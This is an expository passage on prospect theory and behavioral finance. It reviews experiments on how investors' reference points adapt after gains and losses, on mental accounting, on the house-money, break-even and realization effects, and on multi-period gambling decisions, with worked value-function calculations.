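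Sunk costs are payments that a person can't recover, and they can enlarge the loss that she still counts. In 1980, Thaler gave the example of a family that pays $40 for tickets to a basketball game 60 miles away. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game, and they go anyway, though they would have stayed at home if the tickets had been free. Thaler explained that a further loss matters less the more one has already lost. Suppose the drive through the snow is as bad as losing $20. Under the 1992 value function, the drive is a loss of 31.4 units of value by itself, but only 24.8 when added to a $40 loss they haven't adapted to.

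In a 1985 study, Arkes and Blumer ran an experiment with people buying season tickets at a university theater. They randomly assigned buyers to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half, as one would expect if people gradually adapt to what they have paid.

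In one of their questionnaires, a hypothetical airline had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on developing a plane when a competitor brought out a better one. Forty-one of 48 respondents said they would spend the remaining 10%. When the airline had not started on the plane, only 10 of 60 said they would spend its last $1 million on it.

A larger loss that investors haven't adapted to can't explain every case of the sunk-cost effect. In Staw's 1976 experiment, business students split a company's research money between two divisions. Students who learned that a division they had chosen earlier had done badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. When someone else had made the earlier choice, students gave the failing division about $9 million. The company had lost the same amount in both cases, so Staw attributed the difference to a need to justify one's own decision.

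The disposition effect is a pattern in what investors sell, and a lagging reference point is one possible explanation for it. It would be circular to use the pattern as evidence that reference points lag and then explain the pattern by the lag. Chiyachantana and Yang come close to doing this. They found that institutions became less likely to sell a position as its loss grew, and they attributed this to reference points that adapt too little, without measuring reference points separately.

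### Asking what would feel equally bad

Arkes and colleagues devised a measure of how far a reference point moves, which they circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. They asked 141 finance students to imagine buying a stock at $30 and learning a month later that it had dropped to $24. The students then said what price the following month would make them just as sad as that news had. A student whose reference point was still $30 should answer $24, and one whose reference point had moved all the way to $24 should answer $18, another $6 down.

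The calculation assumes that sadness depends only on the distance from the reference point. Let R₀ be the old reference point, R₁ the new one, P₁ the first changed price and P* the student's answer. Equal feelings mean that

v(P* − R₁) = v(P₁ − R₀)

and because v always rises with its argument, the two distances must be the same. Rearranging gives

R₁ − R₀ = P* − P₁

The average answer was $21.49, so the reference point had moved down by $2.51. Another 138 students answered a matching question about a rise to $36. Their average answer was $40.24, so the reference point had moved up by $4.24. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require values for α or λ.

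In another version, the student sold the stock after the first price change and later bought it back at the same price. Arkes and colleagues expected the sale to close the old mental account, and adaptation was indeed larger, at $5.84 after the gain and $3.07 after the loss. In a third version, students owned two stocks, one that had gained $6 and one that had lost $6. Adaptation was $3.82 for the winner and $1.55 for the loser. But only 22 and 25 students answered these questions, and the averages did not differ reliably from those for a single stock.

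Arkes and colleagues proposed that people adapt less to losses than to gains because they move their reference points in whatever way makes them feel better. Suppose a stock has fallen from $20 to $14 and will next sell for $18 or $10, with equal chances. If the investor keeps $20 as her reference point, the whole episode is worth −10.6 under the 1992 value function. If she accepts the $6 loss and starts again from $14, it is worth −13.0, because she feels two separate losses near the steep part of the curve. If the stock had instead risen to $26, she would do best by moving her reference point up by $2. Taken literally, this account predicts no adaptation to losses, so Arkes and colleagues added that a sense of reality pulls people toward the current price.

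Lee and colleagues pointed out that questions about feelings require respondents to compare a remembered feeling with an imagined one, and people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long future events will affect them. Feelings may also follow a different curve from choices. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) describes studies in which people rated how good or bad a gain or loss would feel. Some found that losses had more impact, some found that gains did, and others found no difference. If sadness doesn't follow the value function v, the answers still show that people adapt, but they may not reveal the reference point people use when choosing between gambles.

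### Asking prices with money at stake

Arkes and colleagues also inferred reference points from trading. One hundred students each received stocks that they had supposedly bought at $20 and that now stood at $26 or $14. A coin flip would move each price another $4 up or down. Before the flip, the student named a minimum selling price, and the experimenter drew a random offer between the two possible final prices. The student sold at the offered price if it was at least the minimum, and otherwise kept the stock for the flip. Under this procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in 1964, students do best by stating honestly what the gamble is worth to them. Their earnings depended on the results.

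If the minimum price is as good as the gamble, the reference point has to satisfy

v(P_min − R₁) = ½v(P_high − R₁) + ½v(P_low − R₁)

Arkes and colleagues solved this for each student and found average adaptation of $5.75 after the $6 gain and $5.13 after the $6 loss. With a sale and repurchase, the averages were $6.10 and $5.55. By these estimates, students adapted to most of the loss, whereas in the questionnaire they adapted to less than half of it.

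Much of that difference may come from the exponent. Arkes and colleagues set α at 0.2, far below the usual estimates, because higher values left more students with no reference point that fit their answers. Students could name any minimum price from $10 to $18 for the losing stock, but with the 1992 parameters, only prices between about $12.27 and $14.36 fit some reference point. Even a price within that range may fit more than one. For example, a price of $13 fits reference points of about $13.80 and about $10.70.

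An exponent of 0.2 makes v so steep near the reference point that the equation has a solution for the reference point within about five cents of the asking price, unless that price is close to $10 or $18. The estimated adaptation is then little more than the difference between $20 and the asking price. A student with the average reference point of $14.87 would ask $14.86 for a losing stock that was worth $14 on average. For the winning stock, the corresponding price is $25.74, slightly less than its average value of $26. These prices are good evidence that students valued a gamble more highly after a loss, but they don't show that students had adapted to all but $0.87 of the loss.

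The evidence that people adapt more to gains than to losses is firmer. In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2008; journal version 2010), Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues repeated both methods with students in China, Korea and the United States. In the questionnaire, the Americans' reference points moved by $3.63 after a $6 gain and by $2.56 after a $6 loss. Those of the Chinese and Korean students, whose answers did not differ reliably, moved by $6.15 and $4.21.

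For the trading game, Arkes and colleagues first estimated the exponent α from separate questions, getting 0.84 for the Americans and 0.97 for the Asian students. These values yielded a reference point for only 20 to 30% of the observations, so they used 0.5 instead. With that value, adaptation was $6.62 after gains and $4.92 after losses for the Americans, and $6.65 and $5.54 for the Asian students. Adaptation was greater after gains than after losses for every combination of α and λ that they tried.

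Selling and repurchasing increased adaptation a little among the Americans but reduced it among the Asian students. Arkes and colleagues suggested that the Asian students expected prices to reverse, and that the sale drew attention to the first price change. If so, the asking prices partly reflected forecasts, even though participants knew that a coin flip decided the final price.

### Comparing the candidates directly

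Both methods take the purchase price as the starting point and measure how far people's reference points move from it. Gneezy (2005) instead tried to identify the reference point. His participants owned an imaginary asset whose price followed a random walk, and decided in every period whether to sell. They were most willing to sell when the price equaled its past peak, so he concluded that the peak was their reference point. This conclusion assumes that people sell as soon as the price reaches their reference point. Baucells and colleagues also objected that he did not test the peak statistically against other candidates.

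In their experiment, students saw one price path at a time and gave the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. The paths came in pairs that differed in a single feature. For example, two paths had different highest prices but the same purchase price, current price, lowest price and averages. The purchase price and the current price influenced the students' answers most. The average of the prices in between had some influence, the highest price had a marginal effect, and the lowest price had almost none.

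The results in *Reference Point Formation Over Time* also varied strongly between individuals and with the wording of the question. The wording matters because a neutral feeling may not mark the reference point. For instance, a person might feel mildly pleased with an outcome exactly at her reference point. Mellers and Yin mention this possibility as an explanation for the inconsistent ratings of gains and losses.

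Two studies of choices between gambles found that the status quo was a common reference point. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) had 139 people make 70 choices each and compared six rules for setting the reference point. The most common were the status quo and a security level, which is the best of the options' worst outcomes. They found little support for expectations as a reference point. *Reference Point Formation*, by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, compared the status quo with what participants expected their peers to earn on average and with an expectation that the experimenter stated. People differed, but the status quo was the most common.

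The investor whose share has fallen will sell if her reference point is the status quo of $20. She will also sell if it is the security level, the better of the two options' worst outcomes. That is also $20, because selling guarantees $20 while the $5 flip could leave her with $15. But the participants in Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu's experiment had not recently lost money, so their current wealth and earlier wealth were the same. Their choices therefore can't show which of the two a person uses as a reference point after a loss.

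A reanalysis of those choices offers some support for the model that Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu used. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) measured how far a few simple decision rules could account for each person's choices, then tested whether standard models would produce choices that such rules could account for to the same degree. The 1992 version of prospect theory, known as cumulative prospect theory, failed this test for 14% of the participants. The model that assigns each person one of the six reference points failed for only 1.4%, below the 5% that such a test allows for by chance. However, passing the test does not show that the model assigns each person the right reference point, and a model with six to choose from is easier to fit.

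A reference point's visibility may also matter. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025), in *Varying reference-point salience*, studied World Cup ski jumping, where 50 athletes jump in the first round and the best 30 advance. Until the 2016–17 season, the top ten did not have to qualify, so the jumper who was effectively 30th appeared as 20th in the qualification results. After the rules changed, he appeared as 30th. Under the new rules, jumpers who qualified just inside the top 30 did better in the first round than those just outside it, but there was no such difference under the old rules. This finding is about effort rather than risk-taking, but it suggests that a purchase price may have more influence when a brokerage statement displays it next to the current price.

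### An updating rule

The questionnaire results can be written as a rule for moving the reference point:

R₁ = R₀ + θ(P₁ − R₀)

The rate θ is the share of the price change to which the investor adapts. It is 4.24/6, or about 0.71, when the price is above the old reference point, and 2.51/6, or about 0.42, when it is below. After a loss of L, the unadapted loss is

k = (1 − 0.42) × L

For the stock that fell from $30 to $24, the reference point drops to $27.49, leaving a remaining loss, k, of $3.49. The limit of about 1.5k is $5.25. The investor values a fair coin flip for $4 at −6.34 and stopping at −6.76, so she accepts the flip. She values a flip for $6 at −7.03, so she refuses it. For the share that fell by $10, the rule leaves a remaining loss of $5.82, so she holds the share if it can move by $5 and sells it if it can move by $10.

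Applying the same calculation to the other questionnaires gives a range of limits.

| Students and question | Adaptation to a $6 gain | Adaptation to a $6 loss | Unadapted loss | Largest fair flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, one stock | $4.24 | $2.51 | $3.49 | $5.25 |
| United States, sold and bought back | $5.84 | $3.07 | $2.93 | $4.41 |
| United States, two stocks | $3.82 | $1.55 | $4.45 | $6.70 |
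| United States, later study | $3.63 | $2.56 | $3.44 | $5.18 |
| China and Korea | $6.15 | $4.21 | $1.79 | $2.69 |

The $4 flip is acceptable in every row except the last, and the $6 flip only for the investor with two stocks. These limits use the 1992 parameters. The more recent averages put the limit at about four times the unadapted loss, so an investor who has yet to adapt to $3.49 of the loss accepts both flips.

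The $0.87 that remained unadapted in the first trading experiment doesn't belong in the table, because Arkes and colleagues calculated it with an exponent of 0.2, and an estimate of adaptation is usable only with the value function that produced it. With that exponent and a λ of 2.25, the largest fair flip she would accept is about 600 times the unadapted loss, so with only $0.87 unadapted she would accept a flip for $500.

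The averages may also not describe any individual. An average adaptation of $2.51 could mean that everyone adapted to 42% of the loss, or that 42% of the students adapted fully and 58% not at all. In the second case, the 58% would accept the $6 flip, since their limit is $9.03, and the rest would refuse even the $4 flip. The rule would then be wrong about the $6 flip for the 58% and about the $4 flip for the rest. Some mixture of this kind is likely, given how much individuals differed in the experiments of Baucells and colleagues and of Koedijk and colleagues.

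Arkes and colleagues measured adaptation only to changes of $6, so a constant rate for losses of other sizes is an assumption. Lee and colleagues examined the effects of size and time by giving students a stock that lost between 5 and 40% over one to five periods and then fell again. After each period, the students gave the price that would satisfy them and the price at which they would sell. Lee and colleagues treated changes in these prices as changes in the reference point. The reference point fell further when the total loss was larger and when the student had been losing for longer. Adaptation therefore seems to continue after the price has stopped falling.

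Even if investors adapt to all losses at the same rate, larger losses leave more to recover. A rate of 0.42 leaves $2.91 of a $5 loss and $11.63 of a $20 loss. The institutions that Chiyachantana and Yang studied could therefore have become more reluctant to sell as their losses grew, even if they adapted no more slowly.

Lee and colleagues made the opposite prediction about who sells. They assumed that v turns concave for very large losses, a possibility Kahneman and Tversky had raised because large losses often force people to change how they live. An investor who has hardly adapted to a large loss is then on the concave part and avoids further risk, especially if she expects the price to fall. Lee and colleagues' data supported a link between selling and low adaptation together with pessimism. With such a curve, a larger unadapted loss would encourage gambling only up to a certain size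 of loss.

The different rates for gains and losses may also explain Gneezy's result, as Arkes and colleagues argued. If a price alternates between $30 and $36, the reference point under this rule eventually alternates between about $33 and $35. It stays closer to the peak than to the low because it rises faster than it falls.

The rule has a more serious problem over longer periods because it calculates each new reference point from the last one and the current price. If the stock stays at $24 after its fall from $30 and the rule applies once a month, the unadapted loss shrinks from $3.49 to $2.03 and then to $1.18, and eventually the purchase price no longer matters. In the 2011 version of *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, by Baucells and colleagues, the first and last prices mattered most, and the weights on the prices in between did not fade with age. An investor who keeps giving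 weight to the $30 she paid would still not have fully adapted to her loss after many months at $24.

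## Deciding whether the loss still counts: paper losses, realized losses and the chance to break even

The updating rule gives the part of a loss that an investor has not adapted to. It assumes that she adds this part to the outcomes of her next gamble, but she may not. If she has sold the share at $20 and a friend proposes a coin flip, she may judge the flip by itself, even though she still regrets the $10.

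Economists describe this with mental accounts, which are sets of outcomes that a person adds up and judges together, such as one stock or one evening's bets. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theater and finding that they had lost either a $10 bill or their $10 ticket. Of those who imagined losing the bill, 88% said they would still buy a ticket, compared with 46% of those who imagined losing the ticket. Both losses are $10, but the lost ticket belongs to the account for the play, so buying another would bring the cost of the play to $20.

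In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman put the question to about 500 Americans online and found a smaller difference, 90% compared with 77%.

For an investor with an unadapted loss k, the two ways of coding the loss give different tests. If she adds it, she takes a gamble with outcomes x when

E[v(x − k)] > v(−k)

and if she leaves it out, she takes the gamble when

E[v(x)] > 0

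Leaving the loss out therefore has the same effect on her choice as adapting to it completely.

### Choices after winning or losing $30

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) studied how earlier results affect choices involving real money. The table shows three of the problems they gave to MBA students, with predictions from the 1992 value function. Li and Feldman repeated these problems with about 500 people, who only imagined the money.

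| Earlier result | Choice | If she adds the result | If she leaves it out | Took the gamble, students | Took the gamble, Li and Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9, or nothing | Refuses | Refuses | 70% | 28% |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9, or nothing | Accepts | Refuses | 40% | 17% |
| Lost $30 | 33% chance of winning $30, or $10 for certain | Accepts | Refuses | 60% | 24% |

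After losing $30, 60% of the students refused a coin flip to win or lose $9. Someone who added the earlier loss to the flip's outcomes would have accepted, because either outcome would still leave her with a net loss, and prospect theory's value function is convex over losses. The refusals alone are not strong evidence against adding, because the flip has a value of −44.7 and stopping has a value of −44.9, a difference worth only about 16 cents. But adding the earlier result also predicts that people will be slightly less willing to take the flip after a win than after a loss, and the students were far more willing after a win.

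Thaler and Johnson called this willingness to gamble after a win the house-money effect, because the winner seems to be playing with the casino's money. The third problem shows the break-even effect. After the same $30 loss, most students took a gamble that could win the money back.

With the loss added, this gamble is worth more than taking the $10 (−30.1 against −31.4) because v is convex for losses. But convexity also makes the $9 flip attractive, so it can't explain why students took this gamble and refused the flip. According to *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, Thaler and Johnson concluded that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory straightforwardly accounted for their results.

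### Rules for combining outcomes

Kahneman and Tversky had proposed that people edit a choice, simplifying and rearranging its outcomes, before they value it. Thaler suggested in 1985 that people combine or separate outcomes in whichever way feels best. They would keep two gains apart, merge two losses, cancel a small loss against a larger gain, and keep a small gain apart from a much larger loss. Merging losses of $30 and $9 should help, because a single loss of $39 has a value of −56.5, while the separate losses total −60.4.

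Thaler and Johnson's participants did not seem to merge losses this way. When asked about someone who had to pay bills of $100 and $50, 57% of them thought he would be unhappier if both bills came on the same day, and 34% if they came two weeks apart. In two other groups, 55% and 75% thought losing $9 would hurt more after losing $30 than alone. Thaler and Johnson therefore proposed a quasi-hedonic rule, in which people subtract a new loss from an earlier gain but do not merge it with an earlier loss.

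With the 1992 value function, this rule fits all three majority choices:

1. After winning $30, the student values another $9 as a separate gain, for a total of 19.9 + 6.9 = 26.9. Losing $9 leaves her with a gain of $21, worth 14.6. The average is 20.7, which beats the 19.9 from stopping, so she flips.
2. After losing $30, she values a further loss of $9 separately, for a total of −60.4. Winning $9 reduces her loss to $21, worth −32.8. The average is −46.6, which is worse than −44.9, so she stops.
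3. The gamble for $30 contains no further loss to keep separate. Its value is still −30.1, so she prefers it to the certain $10.

An earlier win no longer protects a player who can lose all of it. Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, considered someone who has won $100 and can stake it on a coin flip to win another $100. He would be predicted to refuse whether he added the win to the flip's outcomes or ignored it. Under the quasi-hedonic rule, and without probability weighting, he is indifferent because winning counts as two separate gains of $100 and losing leaves him with nothing.

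The rule that people keep later losses separate is hard to reconcile with Thaler's own explanation of sunk costs, in which a family minds a drive through the snow less because it adds the drive to the $40 already spent on tickets. Under the rule, the drive would hurt as much as it would have with free tickets. The size of the earlier loss may matter. Half of Thaler and Johnson's participants thought that losing $9 would hurt more by itself than after losing $1,000, and only a third thought the opposite. But Li and Feldman could not reproduce this result, as 79% of their participants thought the $9 loss would hurt more after the $1,000 loss.

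Their replication also weakens the evidence from the gambles. Fewer than three in ten people took any of them, so most refused even the chance to break even. But as in the original study, people took the $9 flip more often after a win than after a loss, and after a loss they took the break-even gamble more often than the flip. Both differences were statistically significant. People may have been cautious partly because the money was imaginary. Chambers (2025) recommended the study for acceptance in May 2025 in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, counting support for 11 of its 17 problems, mixed support for three and none for three.

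The two gambles offered after a loss differ in more than the chance to break even, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that chance. The break-even gamble has a long-shot prize and cannot make the loss worse, unlike the $9 flip. A better control, which Li and Feldman did not include, would offer the same 33% chance of $30 to people who had lost nothing.

How an experimenter describes a choice can also determine which earlier results people combine with it. In *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risk Attitude?* (Weber and Zuchel, 2005), participants took more risk after losses than after gains when the decision was presented as a portfolio choice, but did the opposite when the same decision was presented as a two-stage bet.

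### Paying out a loss before the last bet

A loss on an open position is a paper loss, and it becomes a realized loss when the investor sells or pays out. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that this difference could reconcile studies that found more risk-taking after losses with those that found less. On his account, people include a paper loss when they evaluate the next gamble but leave out a realized one.

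His main experiment had four rounds. In each, a participant could stake up to $2 on the roll of a die. If her lucky number came up, she received seven times her stake; otherwise, she lost it. The lottery was better than fair, since each dollar staked returned about $1.17 on average.

Participants had their money in front of them in an envelope. After round three, one group settled up, and anyone who had lost took the money they owed out of the envelope and handed it over. The other group only learned how much they had won or lost. Both groups then played a fourth round.

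Imas looked at people who had lost the first three rounds. Those in the paper group raised their stakes by 23 cents between the third and fourth rounds, while those in the realized group cut theirs by 15 cents. The 38-cent difference was statistically significant, though it came from only 53 people.

In *Closing a mental account* (2020), Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber repeated Imas's experiment with 203 people in Mannheim, using euros. Among the 115 who lost all three rounds, stakes rose by 4 cents after a paper loss and fell by 12 cents after a realized loss. The 16-cent difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Imas had found a similar fall but a rise of 23 cents, which is outside the 95% confidence interval for the new estimate of the rise (−9 to 17 cents). Pooling the two experiments gives a statistically significant difference of 24 cents, but the original study contributes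 much of it.

The effect was clearer after gains. Among the 71 participants who were ahead after three rounds, stakes rose by 13 cents if the gain was still on paper and fell by 9 cents if they had received the money, a statistically significant difference of 22 cents. Merkle and colleagues also found a 55-cent difference among the 24 winners in Imas's data, whom he had not analyzed.

### The stake needed to break even

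A model that Merkle and colleagues proposed helps explain why participants with paper losses barely raised their stakes. It has loss aversion but no diminishing sensitivity. Someone with a paper loss of k values a further gain or loss x at

λk + (x − k) if x ≥ k

λx if x < k

After a paper loss, each euro an investor wins back counts λ times, and each euro beyond her starting position counts once. After a realized loss, she values a gain of x at x and weighs a loss of x as λx, as in the first round.

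Suppose λ is 2.25. In the die lottery, a winner gains six times her stake. With a paper loss, each euro staked is worth 2.25 × (⅙ × 6 − ⅚) = +0.375, as long as winning would not take her past her starting position. Beyond that point, each extra euro is worth ⅙ × 6 − 2.25 × ⅚ = −0.875. Her best stake is therefore k/6, exactly enough to break even if she wins. After a realized loss, every euro staked is worth −0.875, so she should stake nothing.

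The participants with paper losses had lost an average of €2.67 over three rounds. Staking 45 cents would have given them a chance to win that back, but they had staked an average of 78 cents in round three. Adding the 1992 curvature and probability weights to the model raises the best stake to about 70 cents, still less than 78. Under prospect theory, the average loser therefore had no reason to bet more in round four.

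The model is worse at predicting the amounts bet. It predicts no bets in the first round or after a realized loss, yet participants bet about 90 cents in the first round, and those who had paid out their losses bet 68 cents in the last round. Many participants were probably less loss averse than the 1992 figure implies, or enjoyed betting.

Its prediction for winners is more successful. A person with a paper gain counts losses at full weight only once they exceed the gain, so in the die lottery she should stake up to what she has won. Merkle and colleagues could test this with the 12 participants whose paper gains were under €2, and 11 of them staked no more than their gain. The house-money effect implies such a limit, but the sample is small and none of the 12 staked more than €1.

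### Lotteries with other kinds of skewness

Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 304 people in total, changing the lottery's odds but keeping its average return the same. The next table shows how stakes changed between the third and fourth rounds.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Payout per €1 staked | After a paper loss | After a realized loss | Difference after losses | Difference after gains |
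|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positively skewed | 1 in 6 | €7.00 | +4 cents | −12 cents | 16 cents | 22 cents |
| Symmetric | 1 in 2 | €2.33 | 0 cents | −8 cents | 8 cents | −3 cents |
| Negatively skewed | 5 in 6 | €1.40 | −4 cents | −9 cents | 5 cents | 0 cents |

None of the differences for the symmetric and negatively skewed lotteries was statistically significant. Merkle and colleagues concluded that the realization effect requires positive skewness. In *Dynamic Risk Preferences under Realized and Paper Outcomes* (2019), Nielsen also found no effect for negatively skewed outcomes, using a different task and a different way of realizing losses.

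For losses, the data don't fully support that conclusion. Only 37 people in the symmetric experiment were behind after three rounds. Their results imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −20 to 40 cents for the difference, which includes the 16 cents from the die lottery. The interval for the negatively skewed lottery, about −20 to 30 cents, also includes it. People in that lottery were already staking about €1.70 of the €2 allowed, so they could not bet much more.

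Skewness should matter because it determines how much a person can win back with a limited stake. By staking €2, she can win €12 in the die lottery, €2.66 in the symmetric lottery and 80 cents in the negatively skewed one. In the symmetric experiment, participants who could still win back their paper losses raised their stakes by 11 cents, while those too far behind to do so cut theirs by 38 cents. This result matches the pattern Thaler and Johnson found, but it comes from 22 people and was not statistically significant.

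The chance to break even explains less about the negatively skewed lottery. Most people who were behind had lost only once. Someone who staked €1.67 each time, lost once and won twice would be 33 cents down, and could recover that with a stake of 84 cents. She would have a five-in-six chance of breaking even without betting more than before. The earlier calculations for unequal odds showed that, without probability weighting, she should find this kind of gamble especially attractive. Participants didn't raise their stakes, but that doesn't contradict the prediction, because they were already staking more than they needed to break even.

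### Whether realization resets the reference point

Imas proposes that paying out a loss closes the mental account and moves the reference point to current wealth. If so, a person should then bet as she did before the loss. But in Merkle and colleagues' replication, people who had paid out their losses staked 68 cents in the last round, a statistically significant drop from 90 cents in the first. Those who had received a gain staked about the same as at the start.

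People may become more cautious after a loss because it makes them more loss averse. In *Prospect Theory and Asset Prices*, Barberis, Huang and Santos (2001) modeled a stock market in which an investor's loss aversion depends on her earlier results and rises after losses. An investor whose reference point had fully moved to her current wealth would then be more cautious than before.

The lower stakes may also have little to do with realizing the loss. Participants with paper losses reduced their stakes too, from 98 cents in the first round to 82 in the last, and over that span the two groups' reductions differ by only 6 cents. Merkle and colleagues reasonably measured from round three, just before the groups' treatment diverged. Part of their 16-cent effect therefore comes from the paper group's larger fall in stakes over the first three rounds, before anyone had realized a loss.

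Evidence from real investments also counts against a simple reset. Meyer and Pagel (2022) studied private investors whose funds closed, forcing them to realize their gains or losses. Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024), in *A Clean Slate*, report that investors with forced losses were less likely to reinvest the money than those with forced gains or with paper losses. Reinvesting less after a forced loss than after a paper loss fits the realization effect. But a complete reset would leave investors with forced gains and those with forced losses both counting from their current wealth, so it does not explain why the two groups behaved differently. Investors who lost money may have become more loss averse or lost confidence in funds or in their own choices.

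Weber and Camerer (1998) ran an experimental stock market and found that the disposition effect became much weaker when they automatically sold every participant's shares at the end of each period. This could mean that selling closes the mental account for each share. But automatic selling also means that an investor who does nothing ends up with cash instead of shares. People who prefer the status quo would therefore keep fewer losing shares under this rule, whatever their reference points were.

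Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the reset itself. They had 689 gamblers start with an imaginary $10 and make nine bets, each with a one-in-three chance of paying 2.5 times the stake. They fixed the outcomes so that players lost most of the time. After the sixth bet, half withdrew their balance from one simulated gambling site and deposited it at another, while the rest only saw their balance.

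Among people without gambling problems, cashing out reduced the next bet by about 7% of the balance compared with only seeing the balance. The reductions were about 2% among people at risk of gambling problems and 6% among people who had them, but neither was statistically significant. The three reductions did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment does not show that cashing out reduces bets only among people without gambling problems.

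If closing an account caused the change, people who treated the first six bets as finished should have reacted most. Of the 356 who cashed out, 112 described the game as two sessions divided at that point. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this view affected how much people changed their bets. Cashing out also helped people remember their balance, with about 64% recalling it correctly against 38% in the other group, but the bets of people who remembered it did not differ reliably from those of people who didn't. Cashing out may affect bets through something these questions did not measure, such as the interruption.

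Other ways of realizing a loss have given mixed results. Merkle and colleagues reproduced Imas's effect online by having participants type the word "closed", but the effect was fragile when they changed how the instructions related the last round to the first three. Stivers and colleagues (2020) used lottery tickets and found that people chased their losses whether or not they had realized them. In Arkes and colleagues' questionnaire, students who imagined selling a stock and buying it back had still adapted to only about half of their loss.

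### A rule for coding a loss

The decision to add a loss or leave it out can enter the formula for the unadapted loss as a factor c:

k = c × (1 − θ) × L

Here L and θ are the loss and the rate of adaptation, as before, and c is 1 if the investor adds the loss to the next gamble and 0 if she leaves it out. The experiments support setting c to 1 when three conditions hold, and otherwise to 0:

- The investor judges the new gamble together with the loss, as one stock or one evening's bets.
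- She has not closed the account by selling, paying out or moving the money elsewhere.
- The gamble could bring her back to her reference point.

The third condition has the weakest support, because it depends on Thaler and Johnson's percentages, a replication with imaginary money and a difference among 22 people that could be chance. It also changes the earlier prediction for the share that has fallen from $30 to $20. An investor who still measures gains and losses from $30 now accepts only fair coin flips for between $10 and $15.05, rather than any up to $15.05. She therefore sells if the share can rise or fall by only $5, unless she is thinking beyond the next move, since two $5 rises would also bring the share back to $30.

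A modeler can check whether an investor still counts an earlier loss by varying the size of that loss. If she ignores the loss, its size shouldn't affect her choice. If she bets more after a larger loss, and especially if her bet follows the amount needed to win it back, she is counting the loss and c should be 1. If she bets less than she did before losing, neither value of c fits, and the modeler should consider whether her loss aversion or her beliefs about the odds have changed.

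A refusal is harder to interpret, because k is zero both when c is 0 and when the investor has fully adapted to the loss. Offering her a second gamble can help distinguish the two. Suppose she has lost $30 and refuses a fair flip for $9. If she then accepts a fair flip for $30 that she would have refused before the loss, she had not adapted to the loss and had only ignored it when considering the $9 flip, which was too small to win back the $30.

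## Extending the model to several periods with a fixed reference point

So far the investor has made one choice and then counted her gains and losses. But a shareholder who holds today can sell next month, and a gambler who loses one bet can place another. Later choices change the value of the first gamble because the investor can see how it turns out before deciding what to do next. To isolate their effect, we assume that her reference point stays where it was at the start, that she counts her gains and losses once, at the end, and that she does not weight probabilities.

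### Two flips for $1

An investor can take up to two fair coin flips for $1 each and may stop before either one. Her reference point is her wealth before the first flip. Under the 1992 value function, winning $1 has a value of 1 and winning $2 a value of 1.84, while losing $1 has a value of −2.25 and losing $2 a value of −4.14.

Backward induction solves such a problem by starting with the last decision and working back to the first.

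1. If she has won the first flip, stopping is worth 1. Flipping again leaves her with either $2 or nothing, which is worth ½ × 1.84 = 0.92, so she stops.
2. If she has lost the first flip, stopping is worth −2.25. Flipping again leaves her with either no loss or a loss of $2, which is worth ½ × (−4.14) = −2.07, so she flips.
3. Before the first flip, she therefore values a win at 1 and a loss at −2.07. The average is −0.535. Not playing is worth zero, so she declines.

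The table compares all the plans open to her.

| Plan | Final results and their probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Don't play | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Flip once and stop | +1 (½), −1 (½) | −0.625 |
| Flip again only after a loss | +1 (½), 0 (¼), −2 (¼) | −0.535 |
| Flip again only after a gain | +2 (¼), 0 (¼), −1 (½) | −0.665 |
| Flip twice whatever happens | +2 (¼), 0 (½), −2 (¼) | −0.575 |

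The chance to win back a loss makes the first flip more attractive to the investor, but not enough for her to take it. If someone makes her take it and she loses, she will continue. This was already part of her best plan for playing, though an observer might think the loss had upset her judgment.

Whether she refuses to start depends on how many flips she is allowed. She accepts two flips only if λ is below 2^(1−α), which is 1.09 for an exponent of 0.88. With no limit on the number of flips, she could plan to stop as soon as she was $1 ahead or $10 behind. She would have a 10/11 probability of finishing ahead and would play ten flips on average. With the more recent averages of 1.955 for λ and 0.70 for α, this plan is worth +0.02, so she starts. With the 1992 parameters, she would start only if she were willing to risk losing more than $861 to win $1.

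Later periods also strengthen the case for holding the share that has fallen from $30 to $20. Holding for one more fair $5 move had a value of −16.83, compared with −17.07 for selling. If she can hold for two such moves, she will hold for the second whether the first is up or down, and the value of holding rises to −16.39, equivalent to a certain loss of $9.55. She would therefore want 45 cents more than the market price to sell, up from 16 cents with one move.

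### Why her plan and her later choice agree

An investor is time-inconsistent if she plans one choice for a situation but makes a different one when she reaches it. The investor with two flips is time-consistent. Before the first flip, planning to flip again after a loss is better than planning to stop by 0.090 (−0.535 versus −0.625). Once she has lost, flipping is better than stopping by 0.180 (−2.07 versus −2.25). The first difference is half the second because she has a one-half chance of losing the first flip. Multiplying a difference by a positive probability can't change its sign, so both comparisons favor the same choice.

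The argument holds for any number of periods because the value of a plan is an ordinary average of v over the final outcomes. The reference point must stay fixed so that v assigns the same value to a given final outcome at both dates.

It also fails with probability weighting. The 1992 function gives a loss with a probability of ¼ a weight of 0.29, but applying the weight for ½ twice gives 0.21. A possible loss of $2 can therefore count differently before and after the first flip. *Optimal Stopping under Probability Distortion* (Xu and Zhou, 2013) explains that the standard methods for finding the best time to stop fail under probability weighting because they rely on time consistency. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (Hu, Obłój and Zhou, 2021) also traces the inconsistency to weighting, in a model of repeated $1 flips where the reference point stays at initial wealth.

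### Later gambles and the concave envelope

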